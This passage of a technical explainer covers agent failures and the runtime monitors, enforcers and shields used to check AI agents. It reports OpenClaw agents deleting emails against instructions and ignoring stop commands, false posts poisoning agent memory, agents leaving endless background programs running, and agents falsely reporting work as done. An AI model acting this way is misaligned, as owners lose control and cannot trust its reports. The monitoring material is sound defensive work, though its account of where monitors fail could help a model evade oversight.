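| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 20 real sets of instructions | 47% | Sorting by type improved compliance in a medical test |

All four studies found that a fluent summary can keep the task but omit its limits. The three that measured repeated compaction found that the losses grow with repetition. Their estimates of the loss differ, partly because the studies compressed the text by different amounts. Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules when it could summarize freely, while Opus 4.7 lost more than half when it had to meet a fixed length. The studies also disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries, but they can't separate that from differences in training on long contexts. None of the four studies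 followed an agent for a full day.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks with good results, then connected it to her real one. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails.

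Yue repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent. She believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This is her own diagnosis of a single case, but it fits the experiments well, because her instruction was the kind of limit that summaries tend to omit.

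If she is right, the weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the problem. A small inbox may never fill the context window, so the agent would have had her instruction in context throughout the trial. A company that tested the accounts assistant on ten invoices would miss the problem for the same reason.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the case as *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Such entries establish that a failure happened, but estimating a failure rate would also require a count of the agents that tidied an inbox without incident. Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening, but the owner of an agent that works at night might not.

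### What background runs leave behind

Compaction removes information that should stay, while background runs can add material that the user never saw. OpenClaw's background runs, called heartbeats, shared a session with the user's conversation. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang and colleagues also measured how far a false claim could spread through that session.

Researchers built a closed copy of a social network for AI agents and set up five OpenClaw agents with different personas, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. During a heartbeat, each agent read a post containing one of nine false claims. The claims recommended software versions with known security holes, promoted invented financial products with hidden flaws, or cited papers that don't exist. The user then asked a related question without mentioning the post.

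When the question came in the same session and the post looked credible, the agent with a bold persona gave a misleading answer in 61% of trials, compared with 17% for the agent with a sceptical persona. Access to web search made little difference, because an agent could skip the search or still rely on the post after searching.

The researchers next tested whether the claim would persist after the session ended. They gave the agent unrelated tasks, asked it to save what it had learned, ended the session, and then asked the question in a new one. The table shows the results when the agent had no web search.

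| User's request to save | Only the false post: saved | Only the false post: misled later | One false post in twenty: saved | One false post in twenty: misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit request to review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

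The right-hand columns are closer to everyday use, where a false message arrives among many ordinary ones. Each row covers 45 trials (five agents times nine claims), so the 18% in the last row is eight trials. Web search cut that rate to 11%. The study is also limited because it used one small model and had the same model judge whether each answer was misleading, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

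The first row shows that the false claim reached long-term memory in these tests only when the user asked the agent to save something. This is limited reassurance, because users would naturally make that request. Suppose the accounts assistant reads an email overnight saying that the printer now wants payment within seven days. On Friday the manager, who hasn't seen the email, tells the assistant to save anything useful from the week. The assistant saves the new payment terms without noting that they came from an unverified email.

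OpenClaw has since changed how background runs work. A later version adopted a fix, proposed on 16 February 2026, that removes heartbeats from the transcript only if the agent found nothing to report. George Zhang's code change *Heartbeat* (2026), dated 14 March, added an optional setting that gives every heartbeat a fresh session with no conversation history. The stated benefit was lower cost, since a heartbeat that carried the whole conversation used about 100,000 tokens and a fresh one between 2,000 and 5,000. A later page of OpenClaw's documentation describes an upgrade that turns heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, which users can inspect and edit.

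A fresh session keeps background reading out of the user's conversation, but a background run may still write to the memory files that later sessions load. The run also lacks information it needs from the conversation, such as the manager's instruction to hold the printer's payment. Designers have to decide what may pass between sessions in each direction, and OpenClaw's option is a single switch for the whole history.

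### Two weeks of live operation

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues came closest to observing agents in continuous use in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock on separate virtual machines, four with the Kimi K2.5 model and two with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and largely unrestricted control of their machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

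The study reports eleven cases. Many involve agents that obeyed people other than their owners or gave away private information, which could happen in a single conversation. Several others depend on the agents always being available and keeping state.

In one of these, a researcher asked two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They did so for at least nine days, during which they drafted a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a timer to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than a single heartbeat with the full conversation, if the two figures count tokens in the same way. Nothing in the arrangement would have ended the exchange, so it could have used far more tokens if the tasks had been more demanding.

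The researchers had also tried other ways to provoke endless activity. They asked Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing, and it waited about three minutes, saw no further changes and finished. When they asked it to keep updating a file and check whether it had gone stale, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!". The programs kept running after the conversation ended. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running.

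In that last case, a reader of the transcript would see a finished task, but anyone supervising the agent would also need to know what it had left running on the machine. Supervisors also need to know what agents are storing. Two agents that agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher kept them in a file that grew with each exchange, and they didn't tell their owner.

Agents also reported work as done when it wasn't. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email setup, then said the secret was gone. The owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there, because the reset had only removed Ash's access to its mail.

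In another case, Ash removed several researchers' names from its memory files after one of them complained, and said the record was gone. The names were still in the current session's history, and Ash later showed that it knew one of them. This is a small live example of a problem that Ding and colleagues describe, in which a deleted item survives elsewhere in the agent's state. Under pressure from the same researcher, Ash also said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it kept responding because every new message woke it and it could not mute the channel.

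False reports do more damage when nobody is watching the work. The accounts assistant's manager may see only what arrives through the outbox, so if the assistant writes "receipt sent" when no receipt was sent, that message could be the only evidence the manager has. Only a source independent of the agent's own reports, such as the mail server's log, could show that the message was wrong.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and the software was at an early stage. Although the agents ran around the clock, people started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work on their own. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs were unreliable, so a person often had to notice that a job hadn't run and start it by hand. Missed jobs are also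 failures of continuous operation. If the accounts assistant's daily timer doesn't go off, an approved invoice can sit unpaid without any faulty action appearing in the assistant's history.

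## How does a runtime monitor judge a system that keeps running?

Runtime verification checks one execution of a program against a rule written in a formal language, either while the program runs or afterwards from its log. A program called a monitor reads the trace, which is the ordered record of events, and gives a verdict after each event. For the accounts assistant, the trace would contain invoices, approvals, payments and receipts. The monitor needs no information about why the model decided to pay.

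### One execution at a time

Before releasing a program, engineers can also test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Or they can try to prove it correct, for example by model checking, which examines every execution that a mathematical model of the program allows.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, contrasts runtime verification with model checking, which checks whether all of a program's executions are in the set that the rule permits. Runtime verification checks only whether one observed execution is in that set, which usually takes far less computation. It also works without a description of the program's inner workings, whereas model checking needs a precise one.

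Nobody has a description of a large language model from which to prove how it will behave. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that proof before deployment is impractical for these models because their outputs vary, their developers keep updating them, and their reasoning is opaque. A monitor can still check what the models visibly do.

The disadvantage of a monitor is that it covers only what happens. Unlike a proof, which would rule out an unapproved payment in advance, a monitor can report one only when the assistant attempts or makes it. Testing is also incomplete, and it depends on someone thinking of the right inputs. Summer Yue's small test inbox didn't contain them, but a monitor on her real inbox would at least have read the relevant events.

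### Rules about order and time

Many monitors use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. LTL starts with basic statements that are true or false at each event, such as "pay", which is true when the event is a payment. Logical symbols combine these statements. The symbol ¬ means "not", and A → B means "if A is true, B must be too". Temporal operators refer to other points in the trace.

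- G, always: G p is true if p is true now and at every later event. G ¬overdrawn means that the account never goes into the red.
- F, eventually: F p is true if p is true now or at some later event.
- U, until: p U q is true if q happens now or later and p is true at every event before it. With ¬pay U signoff, the assistant may not pay anyone until the manager has signed off its set-up, and the sign-off must happen at some point.
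- X, next: X p is true if p is true at the very next event.
- P, once in the past: P p is true if p is true now or was true at some earlier event.

A first attempt at rule A would be G (pay → P approve), meaning that every payment has some approval before it. This is much too weak, since one approval on the assistant's first day would permit every later payment to anyone. The rule needs variables, so that the approval and the payment must match, and a time limit. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds both. Rule A becomes:

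G ∀s ∀m ( pay(s, m) → P[0,24h] approve(s, m) )

The symbol ∀ means "for every", s stands for a supplier and m for an amount of money. The statement pay(s, m) is true at an event if the assistant pays m to s there, and approve(s, m) is true if the manager approves that payment. The brackets after P limit how far back it reaches. The formula means that always, for every supplier and every amount, if the assistant pays that amount to that supplier, the manager approved the same amount for the same supplier within the last 24 hours. The payment of the printer's corrected invoice and the late payment on Tuesday evening both violate the formula.

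Rule B has the same shape but refers to the future:

G ∀s ∀m ( pay(s, m) → F[0,1h] receipt(s, m) )

Here receipt(s, m) is true when the assistant sends supplier s a receipt for m, and F[0,1h] requires this to happen within an hour of the payment.

Rule C also needs arithmetic, because the monitor has to add up the day's payments. An extension of MFOTL can count and sum. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a similar rule that flags the third command to a device within six hours.

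Writing rule A as a formula exposes a gap in it. If the assistant pays Acme 900 euros twice on the same day, one approval covers both payments, because the approval is still in the record after the first. A stricter formula could use "since", the past counterpart of "until", to require that the invoice has not been paid since its approval. It would also need the invoice number as a third variable, or the monitor would treat two separate bills for the same amount as one.

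### Safety and liveness

Rules about endless executions come in two basic kinds, which Leslie Lamport described in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact by treating a rule as the set R of infinite executions that obey it.

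R is a safety property if every execution that breaks the rule does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the violation. Formally, for every infinite execution σ outside R, there is a number i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation β, still give an execution outside R. Rule A is a safety property. If the assistant pays Birch without approval at 11:00 and the manager approves the payment at 11:05, the trace still contains a payment with no earlier approval.

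R is a liveness property if every finite execution α has some infinite continuation β such that α followed by β is in R. Rule B without its time limit is a liveness property, since it requires only that every payment eventually get a receipt. However many receipts the assistant owes, it could still send them all later, so no finite trace can show that the assistant has broken the rule, even if it hasn't sent a receipt in a year.

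The one-hour limit turns rule B into a safety property, as long as time keeps passing. If the assistant pays at 17:21 and the trace contains no receipt by 18:21, no later event can undo the violation (although a monitor that acts only when an event arrives may not detect it straight away). A company that wants to monitor an "eventually" rule should give it a deadline, because without one the monitor can never report a failure. The deadline can be somewhat arbitrary, and a receipt that arrives after 61 minutes may do no harm.

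Many useful rules combine safety and liveness. The rule ¬pay U signoff forbids payments before the sign-off (safety) and requires the sign-off to happen eventually (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule of this sort splits into one safety property and one liveness property.

### Three verdicts or four

LTL defines truth for infinite traces, but a monitor has only a finite one. Bauer and colleagues therefore consider every way the trace could continue. The verdict is "true" if every continuation obeys the rule, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the rule ¬pay U signoff, the verdict starts as inconclusive, then becomes true when the manager signs off or false if a payment comes first. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to call the rule satisfied or violated before either event had happened.

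*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that verdicts of true and false are permanent. Each verdict holds for every possible future, so further events can't change it.

The monitor can never judge Rule A "true", because the next payment might be unapproved. After a year of approved payments, it still reports "inconclusive", as it did on the first day, which is logically correct but not much use to a manager. The monitor also gives the same verdict on an assistant that has sent every receipt and on one that has owed a receipt for 59 minutes.

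A four-valued version splits "inconclusive" into "currently true" and "currently false", according to whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it ended now. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies these verdicts to agents, citing *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2010). One of its examples is a rule that every trigger must eventually get a response, which is rule B without the deadline. On the Monday of the printer's invoice, the verdict on rule B would change from currently true to currently false at 17:21, when the payment went out, and back to currently true at 17:52, when the receipt went out. If the hour had passed without a receipt, the verdict would have become permanently false.

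A supervisor could treat every "currently false" verdict as an unfinished job. But it isn't obvious why a verdict based on the trace ending now should matter for an agent that is never meant to finish.

### Rules that a monitor can never decide

Suppose the company requires the assistant to keep checking its inbox forever, so that another check always follows. In LTL, this requirement is written G F check. After any finite trace, the assistant might keep checking or might never check again, so the monitor can never conclude that the requirement has been satisfied or violated.

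Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable if every finite trace has some finite extension after which the verdict is true or false. The system may never produce that extension, so the verdict on a monitorable rule can stay inconclusive for as long as the system runs, as it does for rule A when all goes well.

| Formula | Example | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Monitorable? |
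|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬overdrawn | The account never goes into the red | Yes | No | Yes |
| F paid | The printer eventually gets paid | No | Yes | Yes |
| ¬pay U signoff | No payment before the sign-off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G F check | The assistant never stops checking its inbox | No | No | No |
| G (pay → F receipt) | Every payment eventually gets a receipt | No | No | No |

A property can therefore be monitorable without being a safety property. The second rule is a liveness property, but a monitor can confirm that it has been met after a single payment. The survey *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) reports that an earlier definition did limit monitoring to certain safety properties. Bauer and colleagues describe the belief that monitors suit only safety properties as popular but wrong.

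Rules that can't be monitored are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a collection of specifications for real systems. For 43 formulas (44 elsewhere in the paper), the monitor had a single state and could only output "inconclusive".

A fourth verdict would make a monitor more useful for the last row of the table, "every payment eventually gets a receipt." A monitor with only three verdicts would output "inconclusive" forever. The fourth would still not let it prove a violation, but its output would change to show whether any receipts were outstanding.

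### Building a monitor

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines a monitor as a set of states, a starting state, a function that picks the next state from the current state and the latest event, and a function that assigns a verdict to each state. Engineers can write these by hand, or a program can generate them from an LTL formula.

Bauer and colleagues translate the rule and its negation into two Büchi automata, machines with finitely many states that accept or reject infinite sequences. They discard every state from which no infinite sequence would be accepted. Both machines then read the same trace. If the rule's machine has no state to move to, no continuation can obey the rule, and the verdict is false. The verdict is true if this happens to the negation's machine, because no continuation can then break the rule. While both machines can continue, the verdict is inconclusive.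 Finally, the researchers merge the two machines into one and make it as small as possible.

The finished monitor for ¬pay U signoff (no payment until sign-off) has three states. It starts in "inconclusive" and stays there until one of the two events happens. A sign-off moves it permanently to "true", and a payment moves it permanently to "false". Bauer and colleagues give a rule of the same form from C++ programming, which says that a program must not start parallel threads until it has finished initialising.

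In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula (roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for length n). But for the 54 monitorable formulas among the real specifications, the number of states was about equal to the formula's length.

The second method keeps the formula as the state and rewrites it after each event into what remains to be fulfilled. For example, when a payment arrives, the monitor rewrites G (pay → F receipt) as "F receipt, and G (pay → F receipt)", which means that a receipt is now due and the original rule still applies. When the receipt arrives, the monitor drops the first part. The monitor's state is easy to read because it is a list of obligations.

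Simple rewriting can miss a violation, because a formula can be impossible to satisfy without looking false. Bauer and colleagues discuss G (p or F false), which is equivalent to G p. After an event where p fails, the remaining formula includes "F false", which requires something impossible to happen eventually. Simple rewriting would keep this requirement forever instead of reporting a violation, unless the program also checks whether anything could satisfy it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) notes that Bauer and Falcone claimed without proof that rewriting gives the same verdicts as the three-valued definition.

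### Rule A by hand

Past operators are simpler to monitor, because the monitor only has to store what it will need later. For P approve without variables, it needs one bit, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 at the first approval. With variables and a time limit, it needs a table that lists each approved pair of supplier and amount, with the time of the pair's latest approval. Here the monitor checks rule A on three events from a single day, starting with an empty table.

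| Event | Check | Stored afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, approve Acme 900 | No payment, so nothing to check | Acme, 900, 09:00 | Inconclusive (currently true) |
| 10:00, pay Acme 900 | Matching approval, one hour old | Acme, 900, 09:00 | Inconclusive (currently true) |
| 11:00, pay Birch 400 | No approval for Birch and 400 | Acme, 900, 09:00 | False |

At 10:00 the monitor finds a matching entry that is less than 24 hours old, so the payment passes. The entry stays in the table, so a second payment of 900 euros to Acme at 10:30 would also pass. At 11:00 the monitor finds no entry for Birch, so the verdict on the whole trace becomes false. If nobody renews Acme's approval, the monitor can delete the entry once it is more than 24 hours old, because no future payment could rely on it.

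The permanent verdict causes problems for a system that has to keep working. Suppose the manager approves a payment to Birch at 12:00 and the assistant makes it at 12:05. The new payment is valid, but the trace as a whole still violates rule A. Ferrando points out that if a company blocked payments whenever the monitor's verdict was "false", it would block every payment from then on, including valid ones. Resetting the monitor isn't a good fix because it would also erase its stored approvals.

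The alternative is to drop the outer "always" and check the rest of the formula at each event. Kekatos and colleagues did this with a rule that allows an agent to export data only if it has consent from the last 24 hours. In their invented log, the agent received consent at hours 0 and 50 and exported data at hours 12, 48 and 60. The monitor flagged only the export at hour 48. For the accounts assistant, this version would flag the 11:00 payment to Birch as the violation and accept the one at 12:05, and the log would record both.

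### Speed, memory and existing tools

A monitor for a rule without variables takes little compute because it looks up only one transition per event. Its memory use stays the same however long the system runs.

According to the tutorial *Runtime verification: From propositional to first-order temporal logic*, variables make the problem "drastically more challenging" because the monitor has to store data from the trace and the number of suppliers and amounts has no fixed limit. In *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) gave a general method for rules about the past and a limited stretch of the future. They proved that, under certain restrictions, the memory it needs is at most polynomial in the amount of distinct data seen so far. That bound still allows memory to grow for as long as the system runs, but the method discards data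 that can no longer affect a verdict.

Time limits help the monitor reach verdicts, and they also reduce how much it has to store. For rule A, it needs only the approvals from the last 24 hours, and for rule B, only the payments from the last hour that still lack a receipt. If approvals never expired, the monitor would have to keep every approved pair of supplier and amount for as long as the assistant was in service.

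Several tools can already check rules like these.

- MonPoly, which Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe, reads timestamped events one after another and checks them against an MFOTL formula.
- VeriMon checks the same kind of formula with an algorithm that Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.
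- DejaVu checks past-time rules with variables by storing sets of values in a compact form called binary decision diagrams, though it needs an extension to handle time limits such as the 24 hours in rule A.

Kekatos and colleagues ran all three tools on the same log of recorded attacks on agents, and each flagged the same 347 cases. This agreement is good evidence that the tools evaluate formulas correctly, but it doesn't show that a formula expresses what its author wanted. All three would accept the second payment to Acme.

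Kekatos and colleagues also measured MonPoly's speed on logs of agents' tool calls. It processed between 52,000 and about 800,000 events per second and used 8 to 14 megabytes of memory. An accounts assistant might produce a few hundred events a day, so the checking would add no noticeable delay. However, the original log had only 357 entries, and a longer one repeated it 50 times, so the measurements don't show how much memory a monitor would need after months of new suppliers and amounts.

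## How can a violation be stopped before it takes effect?

By the time the monitor for rule A flags the 400-euro payment to Birch, the money has already left the account. To stop such a payment, the company has to have the harness submit each payment for checking before carrying it out. Computer scientists call software that intervenes in this way an enforcer. It can use the same formula and table of approvals as the monitor. The rules it can guarantee depend on how it can intervene and which events it can prevent.

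### Enforcers that can only halt

The simplest enforcer terminates a program that is about to break a rule. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules such enforcers can guarantee.

Schneider describes these enforcers as security automata. Like a monitor, a security automaton changes state as it reads events, but each of its states permits only certain steps. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that permits every step. When the program first reads a file, the automaton moves to a state that permits everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the automaton has no move for that step, and the enforcer terminates the program before the message goes out.

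The enforcer sees only the steps taken so far, which limits the rules it can guarantee. It can't apply a rule that compares an execution with others that might have happened. A ban on leaking secrets can be such a rule, because a leak depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. The enforcer also can't wait for a later step to repair a violation, because the program might stop first. And it can't act on a violation that no finite number of steps would reveal. Schneider proves that only safety properties avoid all three problems.

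An enforcer that can only halt an agent can't guarantee that every payment eventually gets a receipt, because it can't force the agent to act. In a similar example from Schneider, a customer pays for a service. The enforcer can stop the seller from doing anything else until the customer has been served, but the seller may do nothing.

Some safety properties also can't be enforced by terminating the program. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. An enforcer can detect the violation but can't prevent it, because time passes whether or not the program is running. Rule B has the same problem. If the assistant pays at 17:21 and still hasn't sent the receipt at 18:20, terminating it only ensures that the receipt won't be sent. A deadline counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable, since a terminated program takes no more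 steps, but the supplier still wouldn't get a receipt.

Terminating an always-on assistant over one payment would also end all its other work. Schneider considers notifying the program instead, so that it can try a different step. This option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules, but it would make a practical difference to the company, because an assistant told that Birch's payment lacks approval can ask the manager to approve it.

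### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes an enforcer that turns the sequence of actions a program attempts into a corrected sequence. Like a security automaton, an edit automaton can terminate the program, but it can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action the program didn't attempt.

Suppression fits rule A well. The enforcer drops the 11:00 payment to Birch, and the assistant carries on. When the manager approves the payment at 12:00, the enforcer lets the 12:05 payment through. Suppression also avoids the monitor's permanent "false" verdict, because the sequence of payments that reached the bank still satisfies the rule.

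Inserting actions helps enforce rules that require something to happen. The enforcer could send the supplier a standard receipt as soon as the bank reports the payment, even if the assistant fails to. But the enforcer can insert only actions it is able to perform. To send a receipt, it needs access to the mail account, the supplier's address and the amount.

An edit automaton can also combine the two powers by holding back an action until the program has attempted the rest of an acceptable sequence, then releasing everything together. This works only if the program can continue without the result of the held action. If the enforcer held the printer's payment until the assistant produced the receipt, the payment would be blocked forever, because the assistant writes the receipt only after the bank reports that the payment has gone through.

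### Leaving good executions alone

An enforcer that blocked every payment would never break rule A, but it would be useless. To exclude such enforcers, researchers require an enforcer to be both sound and transparent. Let R be the set of executions that obey the rule, σ the execution the program attempts, and E(σ) the execution that results after the enforcer intervenes.

- Soundness: E(σ) is in R for every σ. Whatever the program attempts, the result obeys the rule.
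- Transparency: if σ is in R, then E(σ) = σ. The enforcer doesn't change an execution that already obeys the rule.

The automatic receipt is sound for rule B but not transparent. On the Monday of the printer's invoice, the assistant sent its own receipt at 17:52, within the hour. With the enforcer in place, the printer would have received two receipts, or only the standard one if the enforcer suppressed the assistant's. An enforcer that waited until shortly before the 18:21 deadline would interfere less, but it would have to be triggered by the passage of time instead of a new event.

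When an execution breaks the rule, soundness and transparency require only that the enforcer make the result acceptable. An enforcer could block the payment to Birch and every later action and still meet both requirements, because the assistant's attempted sequence broke rule A at 11:00. A company that wants the rest of its invoices paid has to specify that separately.

### Events that an enforcer can only observe

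Schneider's problem with the clock is one case of a more general problem. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, first published in 2012) divides events into those an enforcer can control, meaning it can prevent them by terminating the program or refusing permission, and those it can only observe. It can only observe the passing of time, and the same is often true of an administrator's decision to change someone's permissions.

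A rule can be enforceable even if it mentions events the enforcer can only observe. One of the paper's examples forbids any login for three time units after a failed attempt. The enforcer can't prevent the failed attempt or control the passage of time, but it can refuse logins until the three units have passed. Another example requires a delivery within three time units of each request. This rule is violated when time runs out without a delivery, so there is no action the enforcer could refuse to prevent the violation.

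Basin and colleagues turn this contrast into an exact test for enforcers that can only terminate or refuse. A rule is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions. First, every execution that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that ends in an action the enforcer can refuse and that no continuation could bring back into compliance. The enforcer can then refuse that action before the violation becomes certain. Second, the rule must permit the empty execution. Third, a program must be able to determine whether any given finite execution can be continued without a violation.

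For the accounts assistant, the harness can hold back a payment, a receipt or an approval request. It can't stop an email from arriving, or stop a company such as an electricity supplier from collecting an automatic debit from the account under an earlier agreement.

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can the enforcer prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A: approval in the last 24 hours | A payment by the assistant | Yes |
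| B: receipt within an hour | The passing of time | No |
| C, counting only the assistant's payments | A payment by the assistant | Yes |
| C, counting all money that leaves the account | A payment or an automatic debit | Only the payment |

Rule A passes the test even though approvals expire, because an expired approval does no harm until the assistant tries to use it. Rule C fails as the company wrote it, because it covers all the money that leaves the account. If the assistant has paid out 4,900 euros and a debit of 300 arrives, the total rises to 5,200 and exceeds the limit, even though every payment was within the limit when the assistant made it.

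The company could limit only the assistant's payments, which an enforcer can control completely, but the account might then lose more than 5,000 euros in a day. Or it could keep the rule and have the enforcer apply a stricter one that leaves room for the debit. Schneider had pointed out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original but forbids some acceptable executions. It is hard to find a rule that is strict enough but no stricter than necessary.

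### Shields

A shield calculates that stricter rule. It blocks any action after which events outside its control could force a violation. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues developed the method in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware controllers that are too complex to prove correct. In one of their examples, the controller runs the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The lights must never be green for both roads, must be red for both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must be red for both before the green moves from one road to the other.

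Traffic lights have to show something at every moment, so a program that enforces safety rules on them can't halt them or delay signals to wait for more information. Such a program, called a shield, reads each output of the controller and immediately replaces any that is forbidden. If the controller turns both roads green, for example, the shield changes at least one of them to red. Otherwise it passes the output through, so the controller can still adjust the timing to traffic and weather. Bloem and colleagues call this minimum interference. Their tool built the shield in a fraction of a second, although in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the rules.

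*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Each time the agent opens or closes the valve, it must stay in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear. While the valve is open, up to two litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. A check for whether the tank is full would let the agent open the valve at 95 litres. The shield blocks opening it above 93 litres, because six litres could flow in before the agent is allowed to close it.

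To calculate such limits, the shield's designers need the rule and a model of the agent's surroundings. The model must include everything relevant that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen. The designers then treat the situation as a game between the agent and its surroundings, in which the surroundings win if the rule is ever broken. This makes the guarantee hold even in the worst case.

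Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to solve the game by working backwards. Let D₀ be the set of unsafe states, in which the rule is already broken. Each pass enlarges the set:

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ together with every state in which, whatever the agent does, the surroundings have a reply that leads into Dₙ.

The calculation stops when a pass adds no more unsafe states. The remaining states make up the winning region, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield allows an action only if every possible response from the surroundings leaves the agent in that region. In a model with finitely many states, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of states and moves.

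### A debit that may still arrive

Suppose 4,000 euros have left the company's account today, and one automatic debit of 300 euros may still arrive. The assistant tries to pay an approved invoice for 800 euros. A simple check of rule C adds 800 to 4,000, gets 4,800 and allows the payment.

Each of the shield's states records how much money has left the account today and whether the debit may still come. In each round, the assistant makes a payment or waits, and then the debit arrives or doesn't.

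The unsafe states are those with a total above 5,000. The first pass adds every state with a total above 4,700 and the debit still outstanding, because the debit could push the total over the limit even if the assistant made no more payments. The second pass adds nothing. If the total is 4,700 or less, the assistant can always keep it within 5,000 by waiting, whether or not the debit arrives.

| Left the account today | Can the debit still arrive? | State |
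|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | No | Unsafe, because the limit is broken |
| 4,800 | Yes | Dangerous, because the debit would bring the total to 5,100 |
| 4,700 | Yes | Safe, because the worst case is exactly 5,000 |
| 4,800 | No | Safe |

The shield therefore blocks the payment of 800 but would allow one of up to 700. If the electricity supplier cancels the debit, the shield can allow up to 1,000, so the payment can go through. If the debit arrives, the total rises to 4,300 and the payment has to wait until the next day, when rule A may require a new approval.

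A shield can list the permitted actions before the agent chooses, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards and substitute a safe action. In the first case, the harness would tell the model that it can pay at most 700 euros. In the second, substituting a payment of 700 of the 800 euros would satisfy rule C but break rule A, because the manager didn't approve that amount. A shield built for both rules would make no payment.

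On a day when the debit doesn't arrive, the refusal was unnecessary, so the shield is not transparent for rule C. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that their shield blocks an action only if some course of events allowed by the model could then make a violation unavoidable. An enforcer that blocked fewer actions couldn't guarantee the rule in every situation the model covers.

### When the model is wrong or too cautious

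The shield's guarantee holds only if the agent's surroundings behave as modeled. If the electricity supplier collects 450 euros instead of 300, a total of 4,700 becomes 5,150, even though the shield worked as designed. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the agent automatically wins if the surroundings do something that the model excludes, so the shield isn't built to handle it. The shield needs no model of the assistant, since it lets the assistant attempt anything. But most of an office agent's surroundings are harder to model than a bank account with one known debit.

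A model can also allow for so many possible events that no shield is possible. If any supplier could debit any amount, every state would be dangerous, even at the start of the day, when nothing has been spent. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. The company might instead keep the requirement and make the environment safer by asking its bank to cap the debits.

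Another option is to accept some risk. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterward. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that the wind sometimes pushed off course. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, the drone learned faster and earned a higher reward than with a shield that allowed no risk or with no shield.

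However, small permitted risks can add up. In another example, an agent makes four choices in a row and can take a 10% risk each time. The shield is meant to keep the total risk at 10%, but it permits the risky action every time because the agent could still act safely from then on. If the agent takes all four risks, it has a 34% chance of failure. The calculation also needs a time limit, because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if the agent takes it often enough. A day is a natural limit for rule C, but a company that accepted a 3% risk every day should expect about eleven violations a year.

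### A simple controller in reserve

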